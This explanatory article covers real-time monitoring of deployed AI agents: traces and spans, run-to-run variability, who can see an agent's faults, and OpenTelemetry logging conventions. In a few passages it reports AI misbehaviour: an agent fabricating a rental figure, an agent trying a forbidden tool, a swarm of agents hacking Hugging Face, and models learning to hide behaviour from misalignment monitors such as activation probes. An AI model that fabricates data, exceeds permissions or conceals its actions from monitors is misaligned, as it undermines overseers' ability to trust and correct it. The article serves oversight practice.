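# Real-time monitoring of AI agents: who watches, and what triggers a diagnosis

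## What real-time monitoring of an AI agent consists of

Real-time monitoring of an AI agent means watching the agent while it works, so that someone looks for the cause when its performance falls or a run is abnormal. An agent here is a system in which a language model works on a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code or databases. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes (EU law uses the word "deployer"). Much of the practice comes from the older work of keeping websites and other online services running, but agents differ from those services in ways that cause much of the difficulty.

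### Runs, steps, spans and traces

Suppose an accountant asks a tax-advice agent how capital gains tax applies to the sale of a client's rental property. The agent's language model breaks the question into parts and searches a database of legislation. It reads the results and sends a second search for private rulings, in which the tax office has applied the law to particular cases. Then it writes an answer with references. The whole attempt, from question to answer, is one run. A step is one cycle within the run, usually a model call and the tool call that follows it. This run has three steps, the last without a tool call.

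Recording software writes a span for each operation, which holds its start, end, inputs and outputs. The tax run contains five operations (three model calls and two searches), so it produces five spans, plus a root span that covers the whole run. All six carry the same identifier, and each one except the root also identifies its parent. A program can use these links to rebuild the trace, which is all the spans of one run, connected in order and by cause. The scheme is older than agents. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many software companies use, and its documentation page *Traces* explains the scheme with a small greeting program. Newer OpenTelemetry conventions extend it to generative AI. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes how these conventions represent each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span. Spans, error codes, token counts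 and response times together make up the agent's telemetry.

A success status code is a fair sign that an ordinary web service is healthy, but weak evidence that an agent is. The search for rulings can run without error and return a ruling that does not apply to the client, and every span in the trace will still be marked successful. The failure may also appear late. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an out-of-date memory record that the agent reads at step 3 may cause no visible failure until step 18.

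### Why testing before release is not enough

The same agent can handle the same request well once and badly the next time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same 50 professional tasks, five times each under identical settings. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed score band (pass, partial or fail) from one run to another. On a second benchmark, with some newer models, the range was 27.3% to 42.4%. One model also repeated a larger set of 87 tasks, passing 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A developer who had tested each task once could easily have mistaken luck for competence. The percentages are also unstable. That model's results varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks but on 46.0% of the 50, which came from the same set.

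An agent's score can vary widely between runs of the same task. In one case in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of one model on one task scored from 0.000 to 0.679, although the researchers had reset the software to the same state each time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources of such variation: randomness in the model's output and in its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan between attempts.

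*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its repeated attempts that succeed. The value is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 when it succeeds four times in five, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The researchers deliberately score consistent failure as highly as consistent success, because a predictable failure is easier to plan around than an occasional one. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

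Even if an agent were perfectly repeatable, its tests would become outdated because its surroundings change. Model providers replace models. Sediqin and colleagues compared two newer model versions with their predecessors. Both varied less on the second benchmark, but one varied more on the first, and most of these differences were within the margin of error. An upgrade therefore gives operators no assurance of consistent results on their own tasks. Tools also change, and *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that configuration changes on the servers that connect agents to tools often cause actions to fail. Data such as tax rulings go out of date. Users and operators also attach new tools or adapt the model in ways that nobody tested, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted in arguing for oversight of agents in use.

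Academic researchers were slow to evaluate agents after deployment. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 academic studies of agent evaluation and 27 industry sources. Of the academic studies, 125 evaluated agents only before deployment, compared with 12 of the industry sources. The main search dates from June 2024, so these counts describe the field's early state. By 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, was calling monitoring after deployment a "crucial practice", citing the variability of AI systems as one reason.

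### The observability scenario and the Luna case

Observability is the degree to which people can work out what is happening inside a system from the data it emits. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario to define what observability requires of an agent. The paper presents a method for reviewing an agent's design, with a catalogue of eleven scenarios, one for each quality an agent should have. The catalogue includes only scenarios that had occurred in a real deployment and fitted a six-part template with a checkable outcome.

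The researchers then applied the method to Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references. Most of the researchers work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and two work at Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna. The table compares the general observability scenario with Luna's version.

| Part | General scenario | Luna |
|---|---|---|
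| Source | A monitoring system, a system administrator or an external evaluator | A monitoring component |
| Stimulus | A request for real-time diagnosis after an event such as performance degradation or abnormal execution | An alert after a growing number of low user scores for advice on small-business tax deductions |
| Artefact | The log repository | The log repository |
| Environment | A complex, real-time setting that needs continuous monitoring, logging and analysis | Continuous monitoring of the assistant |
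| Response | A log for each span of the agent's behaviour | Automatic logging of all queries, responses and user feedback |
| Measure | Granularity and completeness of the log | 100% of queries, responses and feedback in the log |

The source is the person or system that checks how the agent is doing. An administrator works for the operator and can change or stop the agent, while an external evaluator is independent of both the operator and the agent's developer. The stimulus is the event that starts a diagnosis. The response in the general scenario calls for reasoning, planning, workflow, task, tool, evaluation and model spans. This list is close to the hierarchy that *AgentTrace* (2026) credits to an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *AgentOps* by Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024).

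An agent has to start logging before anyone asks for a diagnosis. Otherwise, it would have no record of the decline that prompted the request. Luna's version does this by logging everything automatically.

Before the review, Luna's design had no support for observability. Tax professionals could already score its answers, which provided a warning signal, but no common record linked a low score to the search results and model output behind it. The review added a layer, which the paper calls AgentOps infrastructure, to log the input and output of every component along with queries, responses and feedback. The team also decided to collect questions with known good answers, from the tax office's public forum and from experts, to judge later output against. If scores for small-business deductions then began to fall, an administrator could check whether the search had returned outdated rulings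 (Luna refreshes its copy weekly) or the model had misread the right ones.

The evidence is a qualitative design review in which architects, developers and product managers walked through the scenarios and agreed on changes. It shows that a working product can reach its users with no means of diagnosing a decline, and that a structured review can expose the gap. The paper doesn't report the number of alerts, the false-alarm rate, or how long a fall in quality lasted before anyone noticed. The observability measure doesn't include detection results either, so a team could meet the 100% target by logging every query without ever opening the log. The same catalogue does include time to detect a vulnerability among its security measures and the rate of threat detection among its safety measures.

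### Two triggers

Of the two events in the stimulus, performance degradation is a lasting fall in quality, speed or cost-efficiency across many runs. It becomes visible when someone compares recent runs with a baseline, the agent's measured normal behaviour. Abnormal execution is a single run that departs from expected behaviour, for example by looping or misusing a tool. It becomes visible when someone compares that run with what it should have done.

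Keeping the two separate matters because an agent's results vary even when nothing is wrong. An agent that normally answers 90 of 100 questions correctly will give around ten poor answers in the next hundred, give or take three. One poor answer is therefore almost no evidence of degradation, while thirty in a hundred is strong evidence.

A single run can still warrant an alarm. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an existing appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no free slot. All the tool calls can return a success code, and the agent's average performance may be excellent, but the run broke an explicit condition. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

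Luna's design has a route for each trigger. One trigger, the growing number of low scores, comes from many runs. When a professional disputes one recommendation, that case goes to tax experts and must be resolved within 48 hours.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* is more doubtful about the units. It argues that a single model call is too fine-grained, that a full run takes a lot of work to examine, and that a distribution over runs is unavailable in production because it requires too many runs. The last objection is too strong for a busy operator, whose users supply new runs all day. But production lacks repeats of the same task, so a drop in Luna's scores at the height of tax season could mean either that the agent had become worse or that the questions had become harder.

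### Live checks and stored logs

Monitoring a run in progress does not require a stored log. Chan and colleagues made this distinction in 2024 by comparing it to text messaging, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message immediately, whether or not anyone keeps the chat history. This matters to business customers who do not want a supplier to hold their confidential data. Some cloud companies already offered such customers language models without logging, subject to live monitoring for abuse, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

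A live check catches only what a monitor can recognise at that moment. Chan and colleagues considered it best suited to clear rules, such as those on tool limits, permissions, leaks of sensitive information, and usage caps. In the tax example, a live check could block an answer that exposed another client's details. It would probably pass a well-written answer that relied on a superseded ruling. Whoever discovered the mistake a month later would need the log to find out which other clients had received the same advice.

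Degradation falls between these cases. An operator needs some record of past runs to notice it, but a weekly average score is enough. Explaining the decline requires the text of the queries. That is why a log repository is central to the *AgentArcEval* scenario, which concerns diagnosis, while live monitoring in the sense of Chan and colleagues can work without one. Full logging puts privacy at risk. Luna's design aims to filter out 99% of sensitive data and log 100% of queries, so some of the sensitive data that the filter misses may end up in the log.

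### The four phases of operation

Researchers call the upkeep of agents in use AgentOps, short for agent system operations. In 2025, Wang and colleagues divided it into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution, a sequence they took from conventional software operations. They kept the four phases in a 2026 survey but renamed the third "root cause localization".

A refund service from the later survey shows the sequence. One agent checks whether a customer qualifies, and a second sends the refund request to the payment system. After a change in format, the first agent labels a field "reason" where the second requires "refund_reason_code", and the payment system rejects the request. Monitoring has collected both agents' logs and traces, along with checkpoints (saved copies of the system's state). Anomaly detection flags the rejected request. Root cause analysis follows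 the trace back from the second agent, where the error appeared, to the first, where it began. Resolution returns the system to a healthy checkpoint and replays the affected steps. In other cases, resolution may mean calling an engineer.

Wang and colleagues also measured what the phases add, using 96 runs of small workflows of this kind. They had planted a mistake in 72 of the runs. With no intervention, 25% of runs both reached the correct result and avoided unsafe operations. Repairing runs after the final check reported a failure raised that to 50%. Nearly every run then ended with the correct result, but half had already done something unsafe, such as changing the wrong order. Anomaly detection that interrupted runs in progress raised the figure to 85.4%. Locating the cause raised it to 87.5%, a gain of two runs that could be due to chance, and also shortened the recovery.

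The detector caught all 72 faulty runs and raised no alarm on the 24 clean ones. With only 24 clean runs, a detector that wrongly flagged one clean run in ten would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms. The experiment could not isolate the value of monitoring because every version of the system included it. In the remaining failures, the agent took a harmful and irreversible action before the next monitoring checkpoint.

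## Who watches a deployed agent and what each party can see

Several parties can notice that a deployed agent has gone wrong, but each has only part of the information that would explain why. The monitor is closest to the agent. It is an automatic component that reads telemetry and sends alerts to the administrator. The agent developer is the organisation that built the agent around a language model, and the model provider trains or serves that model. Users see the agent's answers. External evaluators see what they can test from outside and any records a company agrees to hand over.

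One organisation often fills several of these roles. A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff is both developer and operator. An operator that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers has no provider watching its traffic. The table lists each role separately.

| Party | What it sees | What it is likely to notice first | What it can do | What it has reason to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
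| Automatic monitor | Error codes, token counts and response times for every run, plus the text if the operator logs it | Abnormal execution that breaks a written rule, such as a loop or a forbidden tool call | Raise an alert, or stop the run if the operator allows it | It has no motives, but misses any fault that no rule or baseline covers |
| Administrator | Alerts, logs, complaints and the results of the work | Performance degradation, once low scores or complaints add up | Stop the agent, restore an earlier configuration, call the developer | Weak signals, when alerts are frequent or the organisation wants the project to succeed |
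| Agent developer | Code, prompts and test results, plus traces that operators share | Degradation that affects several operators | Repair or roll back the agent, fix the model version it uses | Faults that affect one small customer or would delay a release |
| Model provider | Its own changes to the model, and traffic from many customers within the limits of its privacy promises | Misuse, or a change in behaviour across many customers | Reverse a change, suspend an account, publish a notice | Lower quality after a change that saves it money, and incidents that would embarrass it |
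| User | Their own requests and the answers, sometimes the steps between | A single bad run | Reject the answer, interrupt the run, complain | Plausible mistakes, and anything that is tedious to report |
| External evaluator | Results of its own tests, plus any logs it obtains | Either trigger, often after someone else has noticed | Publish its findings, report to a regulator | Findings that could cost it future access |

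### A changed default setting

Suppose the provider of the tax-advice agent's model lets customers set how long the model reasons before it answers. The agent's developer never chose a setting, so every request uses the provider's default. One Monday the provider lowers that default to save computing power. The agent now often skips its second search, the one for private rulings, and the share of good answers falls from 90% to 85%.

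Every model call and search still returns a success code. Runs have become shorter, faster and cheaper, so alerts for errors, delays and overspending don't go off, and the agent looks healthier than before on the dashboard. The best clue in the telemetry is the drop in searches per run, which the monitor will flag only if someone has set an alert for unusually low values.

Each accountant sees only one bad answer. Some know which ruling is missing and give the answer a low score, while others accept it because it reads well.

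The administrator sees the scores together, but it can take weeks for a decline to become clear. At 100 runs a week, fifteen poor answers in the first week instead of the usual ten could be bad luck. After four weeks, the decline is fairly clear, with about 60 poor answers where 40, give or take six, would be normal. Nothing in the operator's own system has changed, but the administrator may spend days checking the search index and the prompt.

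*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who mostly build on models they access through a provider's interface. The gap in the title is between having evaluation data and being able to improve the product with it. Teams could see that answers were failing but couldn't tell whether the prompt, document retrieval or the model was responsible. The participants' jobs ranged from software engineering to marketing, so the study can show that the problem exists across quite different organisations, but 19 people are too few to show how common it is.

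The agent developer can see more than a single operator can if it serves many operators and they share their scores. With twenty operators of the same size, it sees 2,000 runs in the first week. About 300 of the answers are poor, compared with the normal 200, give or take 13. Scores also fell for all twenty operators from the same Monday, which suggests a shared cause. The developer can then set the reasoning level explicitly and restore the old behaviour without waiting for the provider.

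The provider knew about the change from the start and can reverse it for everyone, but it has little reason to suspect a problem. Shorter responses were the purpose of the change, and the provider doesn't know which tax rulings apply to a client's property.

An external evaluator might see the fall by repeating the same test every week at the default reasoning level, but it would see no change if it specified the level in each test, as is sensible when comparing models.

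This kind of dependence is common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found that 17 used closed models. Prompts and tests had become so closely fitted to one model's behaviour that a newer model could break the agent. One team therefore kept older models running beside the new ones. This protects an agent from a change of model as long as the old version stays available, but not from a change to a default setting under the same model name.

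### Partial information along the supply chain

The most systematic account of who can see what is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in March as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on three online workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, none later than June 2025. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

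The result was six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service.
- Human factors: whether people get transparent, high-quality output.
- Security: where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects promote human flourishing.

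The changed default is a functionality problem that operational monitoring would miss, because the service kept running normally. The list of unsolved functionality problems included detecting degradation and setting baselines. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

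The workshops and the papers both described limits on what each party can see. One workshop participant spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring". According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, developers, hosts and providers "have only partial information". According to another, a model's developer doesn't know how people use the model unless the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on. Buyers can see just as little. Participants from organisations that buy AI applications said they couldn't see what a supplier's product would do with their data. Some also didn't know which AI services their own employees were using through personal accounts.

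These gaps would persist even if companies were willing to share information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a provider's privacy commitments to business customers may further limit what it can share. Participants also pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents. In the tax example, the developer could spot the common cause only because twenty operators had shared their scores, which contracts or professional secrecy could easily have prevented.

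The report doesn't answer the question "who monitors?", though participants raised it several times. One asked a harder question, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also asked who is responsible for remedying incidents, and how outside testing could become continuous when third-party evaluations are "often one-off events".

NIST AI 800-4 catalogues concerns but doesn't measure how often any of them causes harm. The staff worked from notes because they didn't record the workshops. The largest workshop had 157 people. About 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, and some chose more than one role. The people who answer alerts at night were probably a small minority. Even so, the account of partial information is convincing because it follows from how the industry divides its work, and because people at different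 points along the chain described it independently.

### What users notice and report

Users are the only party present at every run, so product teams rely on them. Participants in the NIST workshops doubted that teams could rely on them much. One said that pop-up surveys are likely to be ignored or answered only "by people who are unhappy". According to a paper in the review, people don't report problems when reporting is too burdensome or when they don't know that they can. Another workshop participant asked how to spare users the work of validating and correcting output.

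Scores from a small minority of annoyed users are a poor estimate of an agent's quality, but they can still reveal a change in it if the same sort of people keep responding at about the same rate. This stops being true when the user base changes, for example when a firm takes on seasonal staff who don't yet know where the feedback button is.

A provider can look for dissatisfaction without asking users about it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to read real conversations for signs that the assistant didn't help. The method relies on users reacting to a failure even when they haven't recognised it as one, as an accountant might by asking the same question three times in different words. Users don't have to report anything, and the method can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. But it misses failures that users don't react to, such as when an accountant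 copies a plausible but outdated ruling into a client's file and closes the window. The provider also needs permission to read the conversation. Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its models, has a related limit. Rao and colleagues mention that it can't establish for certain what a user intended.

### How closely people supervise agents at work

The best figures on human supervision come from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed the teams behind 20 agents (14 in production and six in pilot use) and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned deployed systems, meaning those in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers behind each result varies widely.

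The headline figure of 74% is the share of deployed agents that used human evaluation at all, not the share that depended mainly on it, because respondents could choose several methods. Language models acting as judges were used for 52% and rule-based checks for 42%. The 74% also covers checks during development as well as in operation. Only 31 respondents answered the question, so the figure represents 23 systems, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 57% to 86%.

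Among 60 systems, 68% ran autonomously for at most ten steps before a person intervened (also given in the paper as "fewer than 10"), and 47% ran for fewer than five. Teams deliberately chose these limits, giving up some capability to keep control.

Interviewed teams described their supervision in more detail. One agent investigated faults in online services and wrote bug reports for engineers, but could not change the live system. Another recommended repairs, which engineers carried out. Two teams had a judge score its confidence in each response. Experts received the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, cases where the judge was confident but wrong would go unnoticed. All the teams that used a judge combined it with human review.

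Human review is also slow in some fields. People discovered an AI insurance agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. A person who "intervenes" is often not watching the agent run. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Someone who reads the output in the morning can judge the answer, but will probably miss that an agent tried a forbidden tool overnight before getting a good result another way.

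A step limit shows how often a person gets a chance to intervene, but not how often they approve, correct or interrupt the agent. Even an approval rate would be ambiguous, because a user who approves 99 requests in 100 may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading the requests. An operator could tell which by inserting a few faulty but harmless requests and counting how many the user rejects.

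The sample probably makes supervision look more common than it is. The researchers began with teams in their own professional network and found others from there. They recruited survey respondents through events linked to Berkeley, an online course and social media. Company policies determined who could accept an interview. Most case-study teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The study also set out to learn from successful deployments, so a team that left its agent unsupervised and had to withdraw it would be unlikely to appear. Pan and colleagues advise treating the results as qualitative evidence about how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

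The step figure is weaker still because agents now run for far longer than they did at the time of the interviews, when state-of-the-art models included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. An extreme case is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a hack by a swarm of OpenAI agents that was investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, and these often ran to millions of tokens, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Ordinary office agents produce much less, but a person who had to approve every tenth step of a day-long run would have little time for anything else. The finding that most agents stop within ten steps is best read as describing cautious practice in 2025.

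As runs get longer, automatic reviewers take over more of the transcript reading. METR also used AI to analyse the transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and its investigators were unsure how far they could trust the results.

### How OpenAI watches its own agents

A laboratory that uses its own agents is their provider, developer and operator. It knows when a default has changed, and the people who suffer from the change work in the same company. This removes much of the information gap that NIST describes.

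OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes such a system, which covers the company's internal traffic. It is meant to detect misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) and unauthorised actions early enough for people to step in before an incident escalates.

Four automated layers come before any human response. The first consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numerical activity inside a model while it works. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow in that order. This order makes sense because probes need little compute and can run on almost all traffic, while human and automated investigators can examine only a small part of it.

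Activation probes require access to a model's internals, so an operator that rents a closed model through an API can't use them. This gives the provider an advantage that doesn't depend on seeing many customers.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. It also tries to avoid giving agents an incentive to hide what they do. If a developer trains a model to stop setting off a monitor, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Some researchers in the NIST review therefore expect developers to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs to keep agents open to inspection, a trade-off called the "monitorability tax".

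This system is designed to find individual runs in which an agent does something it shouldn't. It isn't designed to catch the fault in the tax example, where the quality of advice declines slightly without any misconduct. A second document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), separates internal use from external deployment. The company tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely for internal use, while its stated aim for external deployment is to protect against misuse and misalignment "at scale". A provider with elaborate safety monitoring may therefore not be checking whether an operator's agent does its job well.

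When one company builds the agent, runs it and reviews the alerts, nobody with a different interest sees the evidence unless the company shows it to them. One participant at the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Even outside investigators may depend on the company they are investigating. Hall and Thompson report that during its work on the Hugging Face incident, METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and later to 400 million.

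### Operator or provider

The main argument for leaving monitoring to the operator is that the operator knows the task. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark, partly because each client had its own tools and requirements. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring in production, and comparisons between versions. A provider would find it even harder to define a good answer. The operator also learns the outcome, such as whether the tax office accepted the return, and can switch the agent off within minutes. Privacy is another reason, since 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data.

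However, many operators lack the resources to monitor agents thoroughly. Participants at the NIST workshops mentioned the cost, especially for long agent tasks, and the difficulty of hiring people who understand monitoring. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Another said that no one would build monitoring unless customers wanted it, because customers would otherwise have no reason to pay for the extra feature.

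Developers and providers see many more runs than a single operator does, which helps most with rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, an operator with 100 runs a week will see it about once every two years. A provider that handles a million similar runs a week will see it about 100 times a week and can work out what the cases have in common.

Large totals can also hide a fault. Suppose only one of the twenty tax firms had suffered, because its clients' affairs depended on private rulings. The developer's weekly total would have risen from about 200 poor answers to 205, well within normal variation. The developer could examine each firm separately, but it would then have no more runs to examine than the firm itself, and it would know less about the clients.

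Whether the provider or the operator should watch for a fault depends largely on whether someone can recognise it without knowing the task. A loop, a leaked password or an attempt to get round a restriction looks much the same in a tax firm and a hospital, so a provider is well placed to find it. But only people who know tax law can spot an answer based on the wrong ruling, so the operator, even a small one, must remain responsible for judging the work. The argument for relying on the provider is weaker still where the provider profits from the change that caused the harm, and it fails entirely for models that operators download and run themselves. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

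However, the operator can't find causes outside its own system, so the provider should notify it of changes, which takes much less work than monitoring. A dated message about the new default would have spared the administrator in the tax firm a month of uncertainty. Operators can ask for contracts that require this notice and let them stay on a fixed model version for a stated period. Developers can help by setting every important option explicitly and recording its value with each run, so that a change by the provider either has no effect or leaves a visible trace.

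## What the agent's log records

The code around an agent writes the agent's log as spans while the agent runs. Developers decide what the spans contain before any fault occurs, and their choices limit which faults the operator can later explain.

### How code writes a span

For example, just before the tax-advice agent searches a database, a piece of code called a wrapper opens a span. It gives the span an identifier, adds the identifiers of the trace and the parent span, and records the time and the search terms. When the search ends, the wrapper adds the result or error to the span, records the time again and closes the span. Another piece of code, the exporter, gathers closed spans and sends them in batches to a store that people and monitors can search.

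If the database belongs to a separate service, the wrapper also has to send the trace identifier with the request. Otherwise that service starts its own trace, and nobody can easily tell which run the search belonged to.

An agent normally sends a span only after the span closes. A tool call that hangs therefore produces no span until it times out, and may never produce one if the program crashes first. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different scheme for groups of agents. The system logs an event when an agent starts, at each model call and tool use, and when the agent finishes. If the system sends each event as it happens, a stuck agent shows up as a start event with no finish event.

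Instrumentation is the code added to record what an agent does. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 ways of recording an agent. Most put the instrumentation inside the agent's own program, where it can identify which agent and which step made a call. A smaller group records from outside, for example at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Outside recording can catch calls that the program's own instrumentation misses, but matching each call to a step then takes extra work. Only a few methods combine the two.

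Recording from inside an agent's software requires new code for each framework (the software kit developers use to build agents). Writing this code takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work while engineers review the plan and the code. In October 2026 it also released the first stable version of a tool that records running Linux programs without changing their source code.

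### Types of span and the fields they need

The observability scenario in *AgentArcEval* names seven types of span. Each needs different fields to be useful in a diagnosis.

| Type | What it covers | Fields that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The sequence of stages through which a request passes | Name and version of the workflow, stages completed, final state |
| Task | One piece of work, such as calculating a client's net rent | Instruction, agent version, output |
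| Planning | Dividing the task into parts | The plan, each revision and what prompted it |
| Reasoning | The text in which the model works out what to do next | The text, if the provider supplies it, and its token count |
| Model call | One request to the language model | Requested and answering model, settings, prompt version, input, output, token counts, reason the output ended |
| Tool | One search, calculation or action | Tool name and version, arguments, result, permission under which it ran |
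| Evaluation | A check of an answer or a step | Version of the check, material it examined, criteria, score |

Every span also needs identifiers, start and end times, and a field for errors. The span types overlap in practice. A model often plans and reasons within a single response, so a planning or reasoning span may just copy part of a model-call span.

The log needs both the name of the model requested and the name of the model that generated the response, because they can differ. For example, a developer may request "gpt-4", and the provider may use a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a separate field for each name. When the provider points "gpt-4" to a newer version, only the field for the model that generated the response changes.

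Prompts need versions too, because a developer can change a prompt in minutes. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's fields for model calls did not include a prompt version, so developers had to add their own. A hash, a short code computed from the prompt's full text, is safer than a hand-typed number because it changes with the text even if nobody remembers to update the version.

Evaluation spans deserve the same care, since a judge can be wrong or inconsistent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the judge's input, criteria and decision.

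Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logging methods usually cover inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer cover reasoning or permissions. A log without permissions can show that an agent issued a refund, but not whether it was authorised to. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but logs should label these reconstructions as guesses.

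### A trace with an invented figure

Suppose an accountant asks the tax-advice agent for a client's net rental income in 2026. The client's ledger lists repair costs under "maintenance", but the agent searches for "repairs". The run produces six spans.

| Span | Type | Time in seconds | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (parent of the others) | Task | 0.0–7.9 | The question and the final answer | OK |
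| 2 | Model call | 0.0–2.1 | Output: a request for two ledger searches | OK |
| 3 | Tool | 2.1–2.3 | Arguments: client 1182, 2026, "rent". Result: $31,200 | OK |
| 4 | Tool | 2.3–2.5 | Arguments: client 1182, 2026, "repairs". Result: an empty list | OK |
| 5 | Model call | 2.5–7.4 | Input: the question and both results. Output: rent $31,200, repairs $4,280, net income $26,920 | OK |
| 6 | Evaluation | 7.4–7.9 | Check that the answer contains all three amounts and that the subtraction is right. Result: pass | OK |

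The fault is visible in the result field of span 4, which shows that the search found no repairs. Yet the output of span 5 includes a figure of $4,280 that appears nowhere in its input. Every status is OK because an empty list is a valid result, and the evaluation passes because the subtraction is correct. The arguments in span 4 show why the list was empty.

If the operator had kept only the final answer, an accountant who knew the client's affairs could still see that $4,280 was wrong, but not why. The ledger might contain a bad entry, the search might have returned another client's repairs, or the model might have made the number up. Each problem needs a different fix, and the administrator couldn't tell which one to make.

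Users of Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search in parallel, complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Ge, Feng and colleagues recount in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) that the team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, the choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live system. The account comes from Anthropic's engineering blog and covers only one product, but it shows that even the company that trained the model couldn't diagnose the agent from its answers.

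An agent's final score can also be low because the benchmark's tasks are flawed. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of agents on an airline customer service benchmark and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the agents' measured reliability by nearly 50%.

### What OpenTelemetry has standardised

If every developer invents names for these fields, an operator with five agents needs five dashboards. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions avoid this by providing an agreed list of names and meanings. In September 2026 OpenTelemetry illustrated the benefit with web requests, which look the same in telemetry whichever programming language or library produced them.

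The basic parts of a trace (identifiers, links to parent spans, and start and end times) are stable, as are the fields for error type and server address. The fields specific to generative AI have the status "Development", so their names and definitions can still change.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed eight operations in April 2026. Four concern models: chat, text completion, content generation and embeddings (which turn text into numbers for searching). The other four are creating an agent, invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents. None is specific to planning, reasoning or tasks. According to a version history by Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 of the conventions added an event for evaluation results, version 1.39 covered the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting agents to tools), and version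 1.41 added an operation for invoking a workflow.

The conventions do not require most of the fields that a diagnosis needs. A span for a model call must record the operation and the provider, the type of error if the call failed, and the requested model if available. Token counts and the name of the model that answered are only recommended. Recording the text of prompts and outputs is "opt-in", so the developer has to switch it on. With the default settings, span 5 of the rental trace could show how long the model took and how many tokens it used, but would omit the empty search result in its input and the invented figure in its output.

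Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A chart built on the old name will show zero for any agent that uses the new one, without an error message. To avoid sudden breaks, OpenTelemetry tells developers of instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names as the default and offer the new ones as an option. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same thing, so each should record which version of the conventions it follows.

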